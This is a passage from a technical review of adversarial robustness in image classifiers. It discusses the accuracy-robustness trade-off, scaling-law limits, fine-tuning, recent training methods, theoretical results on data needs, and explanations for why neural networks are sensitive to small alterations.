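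These averages are rough. Bunzel took the ordinary scores from published papers and model collections and did not retrain the networks. For 94 of the 184 matched networks, no score existed for the same design, so Bunzel used the score of a related design. About a quarter of the robust networks in the main CIFAR-10 setting had extra training data, which can hide part of the accuracy loss. The ImageNet reference scores come from an older training recipe, although better ones exist, and this probably makes the accuracy loss there look smaller too.

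The 17.47-point average for CIFAR-100 also seems to contain an error. The most robust CIFAR-100 network has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its stand-in. The stand-in would then have scored 95.34%, exactly the score Bunzel gives for the same design on CIFAR-10, a much easier task. The 13.96-point average for exact matches is safer to use, though it covers only ten networks. Bunzel's tables are also more reliable than the figure captions. One caption puts every robust CIFAR-10 network at or below 64% clean accuracy, but their average is 87.49%.

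In controlled experiments, the loss of accuracy was roughly this size. Hou and Liu trained two designs both with and without attacks at 8/255, using no extra data. Training with attacks lowered clean accuracy by 11.0 and 9.0 points on CIFAR-10, and by 19.8 and 18.1 points on CIFAR-100.

The most robust networks tend to lose less accuracy than other robust networks. In the main CIFAR-10 setting, the ten most robust are on average 5.85 points less accurate than the best ordinary network, compared with 12.01 points for all 98 robust networks. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has the smallest difference, at 4.27 points. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust networks rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024. Only two of the 184 matched networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

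### More data, larger networks and a possible ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far more data and computation could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For perfectly realistic synthetic images, one formula becomes

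$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ remains. Less realistic images raise both $B$ and $E$, so even an unlimited supply of them would leave a higher loss.

According to the formulas, the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more data with the same amount of computation, beat that 267-million-weight network by about one percentage point of robust accuracy. A larger training run produced the network at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, with 73.71% robust accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues were therefore right that more data would help, but even with 300 million synthetic images, this network's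 clean accuracy was still lower than that of the ordinary network in the opening example.

Bunzel lists a higher robust accuracy of 75.28%, with 93.6% clean accuracy, for a network modified by MeanSparse, a method that alters a network's internal signals after training. MeanSparse networks also have the highest listed scores in the other three settings, with 87.28% under the Euclidean limit, 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet. These AutoAttack scores are upper bounds, and a change made after training could weaken the attack without an equal gain in robustness. A cautious estimate of the CIFAR-10 record is about 74%. RobustBench's most recent network dates from 2024, and many newer methods have been tried mainly on smaller networks, so their results are hard to compare with these records.

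Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that reaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations even with unlimited perfect data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Their record network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, so the prediction extends the trend by a factor of almost a billion. It also covers only one family of networks on one collection of photographs. The exact ceiling is therefore quite uncertain, but existing methods are far too inefficient to reach it by scale alone.

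To see what might cause such a ceiling, the researchers examined the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 classified each image and rated their confidence as high or low. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. So about a tenth of the attacked images no longer seemed to fit their label.

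A stricter count gives a somewhat lower share. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set. Some showed no clear object, but in 39% of the invalid images the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

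Three people from the research team are a very small sample. They also did worse on the clean images than most people would on typical photographs, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. Still, their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images. This weakens the assumption that a limit of 8/255 never changes the correct class, and it means that part of the measured lack of robustness comes from a flaw in the test.

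Invalid images, which no longer match their labels, may contribute to the loss of clean accuracy. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks also create such images during training. If so, adversarial training sometimes trains a network to call an image a horse when it no longer looks like one. Nobody has measured how much this lowers clean accuracy.

### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

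Many developers take a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset and adapt it to their own task, which is called fine-tuning. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy and robustness of 231 networks during fine-tuning, as often as every 50 updates. They used ordinary training, so their results show what happens to robustness when developers train for accuracy alone.

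Robustness rose with accuracy at first, then fell. On Caltech-256, a collection of images of everyday objects, several methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around update 400 and ended near 10%. The researchers think the network first relies on stable features from its original training and later picks up fragile ones that help on the new task. Even the peak was low compared with what adversarial training achieves, given that the perturbation limit was only 1/255.

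The choice of which weights to change also mattered. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, changing only the network's bias terms (constants added within each layer) gave the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. On harder tasks, such as telling bird species apart, training small modules near the attention layers worked better. Attention layers relate different parts of an image to each other. When Li and colleagues tested networks on images in a different style, such as sketches instead of photographs, they found no trade-off. Robustness to that kind of shift closely followed accuracy, as it did for the natural shifts discussed earlier.

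Adversarial fine-tuning can also work by changing a small part of the network. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, found that 5% of the weights received 67.7% of the total training signal under attack. Setting those weights to zero in a finished robust network cut its robust accuracy from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. Zeroing the high-signal weights also cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so they matter for recognising images in general.

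Their method trains only the selected weights. One CIFAR-10 network trained this way was more robust to each of four attacks than when all its weights were adversarially trained. The method also beat LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, by 3.04 points of clean accuracy and 2.83 points of robust accuracy. Training only some of the weights mainly saves memory, since the attacks take as much computation as before.

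### Recent attempts to reduce the cost

Training for robustness also takes more computation. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much. One-step attacks need much less computation, but they can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to stronger attacks drops to almost zero within a few passes through the data. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to attacks that always use the same step size. The network learns to resist alterations of exactly that size and can remain vulnerable to smaller ones.

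SORA varies the step size at random and adjusts its maximum during training. It compares the loss gradient before and after each attack, and takes smaller steps when the two differ, a sign that the loss is changing in a complicated way. Training already calculates both gradients, so the check adds almost no computation. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA matches or exceeds the robustness of earlier one-step methods and has higher clean accuracy.

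Another approach is to attack some training images less strongly. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) identified images that a network classified correctly but misclassified under an attack with only a tenth of the usual limit. Weakening the attack on these borderline images during training hardly affected robustness, and a suitable weaker attack improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on the other images seriously reduced robustness. This suggests that standard adversarial training gives up some accuracy for little gain in robustness, although the experiment used only one small network on CIFAR-10. The full method, which adds a second training term, achieved a better balance between accuracy and robustness than 14 earlier methods on three collections of photographs.

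Other researchers add a component to a network that is already robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a gain of 4.99 points in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all four attacks tested. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) changes the last stage of the network, which normally scores each class with a weighted sum of internal features. Wang argues that these sums react strongly to small differences, which helps the network separate similar classes but also helps an attacker. Scoring each class by the distance to a typical example is less sensitive but also less accurate on its own, so Wang's component combines the two methods.

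Such components need especially careful testing. Wang's component can switch abruptly when the input changes slightly, which causes gradient masking. Wang therefore also attacks several substitute models, including the original network without the component, and tests whether the resulting images fool the complete network.

Hou and Liu let the user set the balance between clean and robust accuracy after training. Their network takes the expected perturbation limit as an extra input, uses it to rescale its internal features, and trains on attacks of many sizes. This increases the number of weights in a ResNet-18 by only 4.6%. On CIFAR-10, the network has 93.85% clean accuracy when the limit is set to 0. With a limit of 8/255, it has 45.16% robust accuracy against attacks up to that size, slightly more than a network trained only for that limit.

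No single setting gives both results. With the setting at 8/255, clean accuracy is 87.44%, which is better than the 84.07% of the specialised network but still 7.65 points below ordinary training. With the setting at 0, robust accuracy against an 8/255 attack is 11.68%. The user therefore has to know how strong an attack to expect, which an attacker has no reason to reveal. The method was also less reliable on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. The larger of two designs reached 21.82% robust accuracy there at 8/255, compared with 39.61% for a network trained for that limit.

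## Can one classifier be both accurate and robust?

For some artificial problems, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust to attack. Nobody has proved this for photographs, and a classifier that is both accurate and robust probably exists for most photographs at the usual perturbation limits. But learning it from examples can take far more data than learning one that is only accurate, which may be why robust networks still lose accuracy.

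### A problem with an unavoidable trade-off

Tsipras and colleagues based their proof on a problem with two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\eta y,\,1)$$

The strong feature $x_1$ matches the class with probability $p$, for example 95%. Each weak feature is a random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the correct class.

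Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and $\eta$ is 0.03. A single weak feature has the correct sign only about 51% of the time, but averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average still leans towards the correct class by 0.03, but its standard deviation is only 0.01, so it has the correct sign about 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average is more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

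Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.06. Shifting each weak feature by 0.06 away from the correct class moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03, so the average is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The attacker can't switch the sign of the strong feature, because that would take a change of more than 1. Tsipras and colleagues therefore call the strong feature robust and the weak ones non-robust. Non-robust features help classify ordinary inputs, but a small change can reverse them.

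A classifier could try to combine both kinds of feature, but their theorem limits how well this can work. If a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$ and the perturbation limit is at least $2\eta$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

When $p$ is 95%, the fraction equals 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is 95%, which a classifier can reach by using only the strong feature.

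The proof works because the attack makes the weak features look exactly like those of the other class. In 95% of attacked inputs, the strong feature indicates the right class and the weak features indicate the wrong one. In 5% of clean inputs, the features also disagree, but the weak ones are right. A classifier cannot distinguish the two cases. If it always follows the strong feature, it gains up to 95 points of robust accuracy and loses up to 5 points of clean accuracy, a ratio of 19 to 1. In the remaining attacked inputs, every feature indicates the wrong class, so classifying them correctly would reduce clean accuracy far more.

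The limit applies even to a classifier that knows all the probabilities exactly, so more data would not remove it. Training only determines which side of the trade-off a classifier is on. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, using slightly stronger weak features. Ordinary training gives it more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training makes both accuracies equal to $p$.

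The trade-off is unavoidable in this problem because an attacker can make inputs from one class look like inputs from the other, and because no classifier can exceed 95% accuracy without the weak features. Whether the result applies to photographs depends on whether they have the same two properties.

### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that photographs lack the first property. They measured the distance between images of different classes in four collections, defining distance as the largest difference in any one colour value. If two images are more than twice the perturbation limit apart, no attacker can turn both into the same image.

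| Collection | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual perturbation limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine broad classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

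The smallest distances are between 3 and 36 times the limit. Yang and colleagues left out a few images from the last two collections, including some that appeared twice with different labels. One image in Restricted ImageNet, for example, was labelled both cat and dog. No classifier can get both copies right, but such cases are very rare.

They then proved that well-separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The proof uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between the change in a function's output and the change in its input:

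$$L=\max_{x\ne x'}\frac{|f(x)-f(x')|}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

If a function's Lipschitz constant is 10, changing the input by 0.03 can change the output by at most 0.3. A local Lipschitz constant applies only to changes up to a certain size from a given input.

Suppose that inputs from different classes are always at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, define a score equal to the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by $r$:

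$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\min_{z\,\in\,\text{class } i}\lVert x-z\rVert$$

The classifier chooses the class with the lowest score. An unaltered input belongs to the correct class, so its score for that class is 0. Every other class is at least $2r$ away and has a score of at least 2. If an attacker moves the input by less than $r$, its distance to each class changes by less than $r$, so each score changes by less than 1 (the scores have a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/r$). The correct class still scores less than 1 and every other class scores more than 1, so the classifier still chooses the correct class.

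For CIFAR-10, $r$ is half of 0.212, or 0.106, which is more than three times the usual limit. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not inherent in the data. But the classes are not separated in the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed, because any combination of weak feature values can occur in either class.

Real networks are much less smooth than the classifier in the proof. Yang and colleagues used an attack to estimate the largest local ratio of output change to input change around each CIFAR-10 test image. This ratio averaged 426 for an ordinary network, 26 for an adversarially trained one and 13 for one trained with a strong version of TRADES. The smoother networks were more robust, but beyond some point extra smoothness reduced accuracy.

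### What the distances leave open

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured distances in finite sets of images, while the theorem requires every possible image to be separated from every image of another class. They argue that close pairs must be rare, since none appear in the test sets.

This reply is weaker than it seems, because a large distance between the examples in a sample can't rule out a trade-off. No classifier for the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues is both highly accurate and robust, yet a sample from it would look well separated too. With 10,000 random weak features per example, even the closest pair from different classes among 50,000 examples would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, far above the perturbation limit of 0.06.

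Yang and colleagues also gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels. The closest training images with different labels were still 0.125 apart, about twice the 0.062 needed at the usual limit. By the same theorem, some classifier gets all of those random labels right and is robust on those images. But it would have to memorise the labels, and nobody could learn to predict the random label of a new image. The true classes are further apart, at 0.212, but that separation alone does not show that anyone can learn a robust classifier for them.

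Yang and colleagues also trained networks directly on the test images, which is normally forbidden. On CIFAR-10, such a network reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack. This shows that a standard network is flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on these images, though it is little evidence of how the network would perform on new ones.

Human vision is better evidence that a suitable classifier exists. People can name the objects in most photographs, and small alterations rarely change their answers. Tsipras and colleagues respond that networks are more accurate than people on some test collections, possibly because the networks use fragile clues that people ignore. If so, a classifier as robust as a person might still be less accurate than the best ordinary network. Bartoldson and colleagues found that, at a limit of 8/255, some attacked images no longer match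 their labels even to people, so perfect robust accuracy is unattainable at that limit.

Robustness need not move the boundary between classes very far either. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the boundary of the best robust classifier with that of the most accurate classifier possible, allowing classifiers of almost any shape. The largest distance between the two boundaries grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation limit, or to $\varepsilon$ itself if the ideal boundary is smooth enough. The result limits only distance, however, and in a problem with thousands of features even a small shift could change the answers for many inputs.

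### How much data robustness needs

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, a learner still has to find it. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose points form round clouds with opposite centres. The noise in each feature is much larger than the difference between the classes, but there are many features. One training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, because its many slight similarities to a new input add up to a reliable answer.

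A robust classifier needs more examples, because it has to know much more precisely how each feature relates to the class. For a range of perturbation limits $\varepsilon$, the number of examples $n$ needed for high robust accuracy satisfies

$$\frac{c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $c$ and $c'$ are constants. At a fixed limit, having 100 times as many features means needing roughly 10 times as many examples. The lower bound applies to every learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

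This is because a small training set gives only a rough estimate of the two centres. An attacker with the same data can shift each new input by that estimate, which removes any difference between the classes that a model could have learned from the training data. The same shift defeats every learning method, so attacks on this problem transfer from one model to another. With enough data, though, a simple linear classifier is both accurate and robust, whereas the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues proved remains however much data is available.

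The amount of extra data also depends on the type of input. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second problem in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Rounding each feature to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for both accuracy and robustness. Images of handwritten digits are similar, since most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Adding a similar thresholding step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed to become robust on digits, but made no clear difference on the photographs in CIFAR-10, so success on digits is weak evidence that a method will work on photographs.

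Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a more extreme problem. A fixed rule, which can be any function, determines the class from a long list of features, each +1 or −1. One further feature also reveals the class, but its value is tiny. An ordinary learner can be right every time by using only this feature. An attacker can set it to zero, so a robust learner has to learn the rule.

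For a training set of 50,000 examples, their construction uses 22 features of the first kind, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The examples cover at most 1.2% of these, and the learner does no better than chance on the rest, on average. Its average robust accuracy is therefore below 51%, even though someone who knew the rule could build a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. Each additional feature doubles the number of combinations, so the data needed grows exponentially.

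Two results from 2026 seem to contradict this. Both use the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of classifiers is by the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. Montasser (2026) proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that the data needed for robust learning grows only in proportion to the VC dimension, if some classifier in the set makes no robust errors. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved the same in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* and extended it to cases where every classifier makes some such errors. In the worst case, robust learning therefore needs at most a constant factor more data than ordinary learning.

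The results are compatible because a worst-case guarantee has to cover the hardest data, for ordinary learning as well as robust learning. Linear classifiers with 10,000 features have a VC dimension of about 10,000, so on the hardest data both kinds of learning need thousands of examples or more. The problem that Schmidt and colleagues studied is unusually easy for an ordinary learner, which needs only one example. Robust learning needs more examples there, but still fewer than the worst-case guarantee requires. In Prach and Lampert's problem, the possible rules have a VC dimension of about 4.2 million, so the guarantee requires millions of examples.

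In both 2026 proofs, the learner draws many random subsets of the training data, finds a classifier with the fewest robust errors on each subset, and takes a majority vote of these classifiers. A single classifier chosen this way can fail no matter how much data it has, because there may always be some alteration that fools it. But different alterations tend to fool different classifiers, so any one alteration fools only a few of them and the rest outvote those few.

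For linear classifiers, the number of votes needed grows with the number of features. Montasser also proved that for some other sets of classifiers, the number of votes must grow exponentially with the VC dimension, no matter how much data is available. Finding the classifier with the fewest robust errors is also difficult. Adversarial training only approximates this classifier, so the guarantee does not directly apply to neural networks.

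Even when a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists, there can be a trade-off in how fast a method learns. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) studies methods that assume little about the shape of the boundary between classes. For a range of perturbation limits, no method can guarantee the fastest possible improvement in both clean and robust accuracy as the training set grows. A developer with limited data may have to choose between the two.

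### When robust training reduces clean accuracy

Robust training can also reduce accuracy on clean inputs when data is scarce. Raghunathan and colleagues showed this with the staircase problem described earlier, in which one function is both accurate and robust. With 40 examples, the robustly trained model was less accurate on clean inputs than the ordinary one, but with 25,000 it was more accurate. Imperfect optimisation cannot explain the drop in accuracy, because the problem is convex, meaning that training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. When the researchers replaced the staircase with a flat line, so that the robust solution was also simple, robust training helped at every sample size.

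Adding correct data can also increase the error on ordinary inputs, as Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*. Their example has three features, and training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. Suppose the correct output is $4x_1+x_3$, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. The first training example has features (0, 0, 1) and output 1, so the fitted weights are (0, 0, 1).

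Adding a second example with features (1, 1, 0) and the correct output, 4, changes the smallest weights that fit both examples to (2, 2, 1). The error in the first weight falls from 4 to 2, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 2. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary equally in ordinary data, the model improves. If the average square of $x_2$ is more than three times that of $x_1$, the model gets worse overall. This can happen even though the second example is correct, because it doesn't show which of the two features matters.

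Their remedy is robust self-training. The developer trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on both sets. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this removes the trade-off for linear regression without noise, given unlimited unlabelled data. In that setting, the robust model's error on clean inputs is no higher than the ordinary model's, and attacks do not increase it.

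*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) found that, in theory, enough unlabelled data can make robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning. Unlabelled data helps because a developer can make predictions more stable without knowing the correct answers, as with the second term of TRADES.

On CIFAR-10, unlabelled data reduced the trade-off but did not remove it. Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images and tested robustness with a 20-step attack at 8/255:

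| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary training with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial training with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| TRADES with unlabelled images | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The unlabelled images improved both measures for each robust method, but the better of the two was still 4.6 points less accurate on clean images than an ordinary network trained with the same unlabelled images.

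The loss in clean accuracy also depends on the kind of alteration. When the attacker could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about a tenth of its width, robust training did not lower clean accuracy. Clean accuracy was 94.6% with ordinary training, 95.0% with robust training and 95.8% when robust training also used the unlabelled images. Accuracy under this attack was 0.2%, 73.9% and 75.1% respectively.

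More data does not always reduce the difference between robust and ordinary models. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, analysed linear classifiers on data like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' problem. A robust learner here uses a feature only if its average lean towards one class in the training data is larger than the perturbation limit. With few examples, the average can exceed the limit by chance. With more examples, it settles near its true value, and the learner drops the feature if that value is below the limit. The ordinary learner keeps the feature and gets better at using it.

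For weak features with a mean of 0.03 and a limit of 0.06, the difference therefore keeps growing as data is added. With a limit of 0.015, it grows for at least the first 1,600 examples and later shrinks towards zero. Chen and colleagues measured the difference using a loss that keeps changing even when every answer is right, so a larger difference need not mean more wrong answers. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that, for medium-strength attacks, more data can first lower the robust model's own loss on test data, then raise it and finally lower it again.

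Experiments on real images have given partly conflicting results on the effect of more data. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially of digits, but reduced it as the training set grew. Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend in the CIFAR-10 and digit experiments described earlier. They attribute the disagreement on digits to a better choice of starting weights.

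### Weak clues in photographs

The proof by Tsipras and colleagues relies on two properties of the data. The first does not seem to hold for most photographs, because an attacker who stays within the usual limits on changing an image can rarely make one class look like another to a person. The second, that high accuracy depends on weak clues that a small alteration can reverse, has more support.

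Tsipras and colleagues looked for such clues by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the digit, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose relation to the digit fell below a threshold. When they used ordinary training on only the most informative pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. As they added less informative pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell.

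Prach and Lampert found something similar in CIFAR-10 using principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the top 512 of 3,072 directions, only about 2% of the variance was left, yet an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. Even the last 1,024 directions, with 0.02% of the variance, gave 39% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. A robust network cannot rely on variation this small because an attacker can easily cancel it.

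The strongest directions were much less informative. The top 16 contain about 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network that used only these classified 43% of new images correctly. Prach and Lampert then combined the top 16 with the weak directions and left out those in between. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on these images, while a robust one reached only 35% robust accuracy. This resembles their artificial problem, in which the large features are hard to learn from and a tiny one reveals the label.

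These experiments show that networks can use weak clues to become accurate, but the theorem assumes that every highly accurate classifier must use them. A classifier that understood shapes as well as a person might not need them, and nobody has ruled out learning one from more or better data. Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy, the share of images on which they could prove that no alteration within a small Euclidean limit would cause an error. One of their networks reached 61.7%. At 5 points per doubling, reaching 90% would take about 50 times as many photographs, and probably more, because the gains shrink at higher accuracies.

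Lack of flexibility is not the main obstacle to making a network both accurate and robust. Prach and Lampert designed one network that reached 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified robust accuracy, depending only on the training loss. Like the adversarially trained network described earlier, Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was far more robust on its training images (about 93% correct under attack) than on new ones (43.5%).

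Better training can reduce this difference. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part. On images of house numbers, this raised one TRADES network's clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. The best ordinary network had 96.66% clean accuracy, so dropout almost halved the gap in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gains were smaller, and with standard adversarial training, dropout improved clean accuracy but slightly reduced accuracy under attack.

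## Why neural networks are easily disturbed

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why tiny alterations change a neural network's answer, and more than one can be true. A network adds up thousands of inputs, so thousands of tiny changes can add up to a large one. It also learns patterns that are useful but easy to reverse. It may have too few parameters to fit noisy data smoothly, and it confidently assigns a huge range of meaningless images to each class. The evidence is strongest for the first two explanations, and the second most directly explains why making a network more robust might reduce its accuracy.

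### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start with a weighted sum, the basic operation in a neural network. If the inputs have weights $w_j$, changing each input by $\delta_j$ changes the sum by $\sum_j w_j\delta_j$. An attacker who can change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the sum most by raising inputs with positive weights by $\varepsilon$ and lowering those with negative weights by $\varepsilon$, or the reverse. All the terms then have the same sign, and the sum changes by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight.

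A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 inputs. With an average weight size of 0.1 and a limit of 8/255, the attacker can change the sum by

$$\frac{8}{255}\times 0.1\times 3{,}072\approx 9.6$$

Now suppose that someone moves each colour value by the same 8 steps, but chooses up or down at random. Most of the changes cancel. If all the weights have the same size, the typical change in the sum is

$$\frac{8}{255}\times 0.1\times\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 0.17$$

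The deliberate alteration is about 55 times as effective, although both change every colour value by the same amount. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it increases with image size.

A network's resistance to noise is therefore poor evidence that it can resist attacks. Random changes would have to move each colour value by about 443 steps to have the same typical effect as the deliberate alteration, but the whole range is only 255. This also explains why training with random noise did so little to protect the digit networks described earlier. On average, noise has no effect on a weighted sum, so training with it rarely includes anything like an attack.

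Simple linear classifiers, which consist of one such sum, are easy to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten threes from sevens, and it misclassified 1.6% of clean images. When they changed each pixel's brightness by a quarter of the range from black to white, it misclassified 99%, although people could still read the digits.

Deep networks also contain nonlinear steps, but designers keep the networks close to linear to make them easier to train. The fast gradient sign method treats a network as if it were exactly linear around each image. At the same limit, it made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits.

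However, the number of inputs alone does not determine how fragile a classifier is. *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that the lengths of all the vectors change as the number of inputs grows. For example, doubling the width and height of a photograph gives an attacker four times as many values to change. But if each new pixel copies its neighbour and the weights stay the same size, the weighted sum for the unaltered photograph also becomes four times as large.

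*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, shows that a small alteration can fool a linear classifier if the sum is much smaller than the length of the weight vector. In the example above, where the sign of the sum decides the class, about 4 steps per colour value are enough to bring a sum of 5 to zero, but a sum of 50 would need far more than the 8/255 limit allows. This fits the observation in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples.

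Deep networks are also less linear than the explanation suggests. If a network were exactly linear around each image, a single step would find the worst alteration. Salvatore and colleagues point out that projected gradient descent, which takes many steps, is much more effective in practice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

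The linear explanation shows how a small alteration can have a large effect, but not why training produces weights that allow this. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, suggest that the boundary between classes tilts until it lies close to the data, in directions along which the data hardly vary. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a deep network, unlike a linear classifier, can at least represent a function that stays constant around each training example. Ordinary training does not require the network to learn such a function.

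### Sensitivity in the last layer

Wang's measurements support the earlier argument that networks are easily disturbed partly because of the weighted sums in their last layer. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average angle between an image's features and the weights for the correct class was 66.8 degrees. At that angle, only about 39% of the features' length contributes to the score.

An attacker who pushes the features directly along the weights doesn't have this disadvantage. A push equal to 10% of the features' length changes the score by about 25%. If the network instead scores classes by their distance from a typical example, the same push changes that distance by at most about 8%. (This assumes that the features and the typical example have equal lengths and uses the average angle that Wang measured in a distance-based network.)

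In a ResNet-34 with ordinary training, accuracy collapsed under a very small attack when the last layer used weighted sums, but stayed high when it used distances. The comparison used only one gradient-based attack, so gradient masking might explain part of the difference. Using distances also lowers accuracy when there is no attack.

### Useful patterns that are easy to reverse

Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks are fragile largely because they learn patterns that really do predict the correct answer. They call any number computed from an image a feature, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. With two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and features adjusted to average zero, a feature $f$ is useful if

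$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]>0$$

and robustly useful if this still holds after the worst alteration within the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

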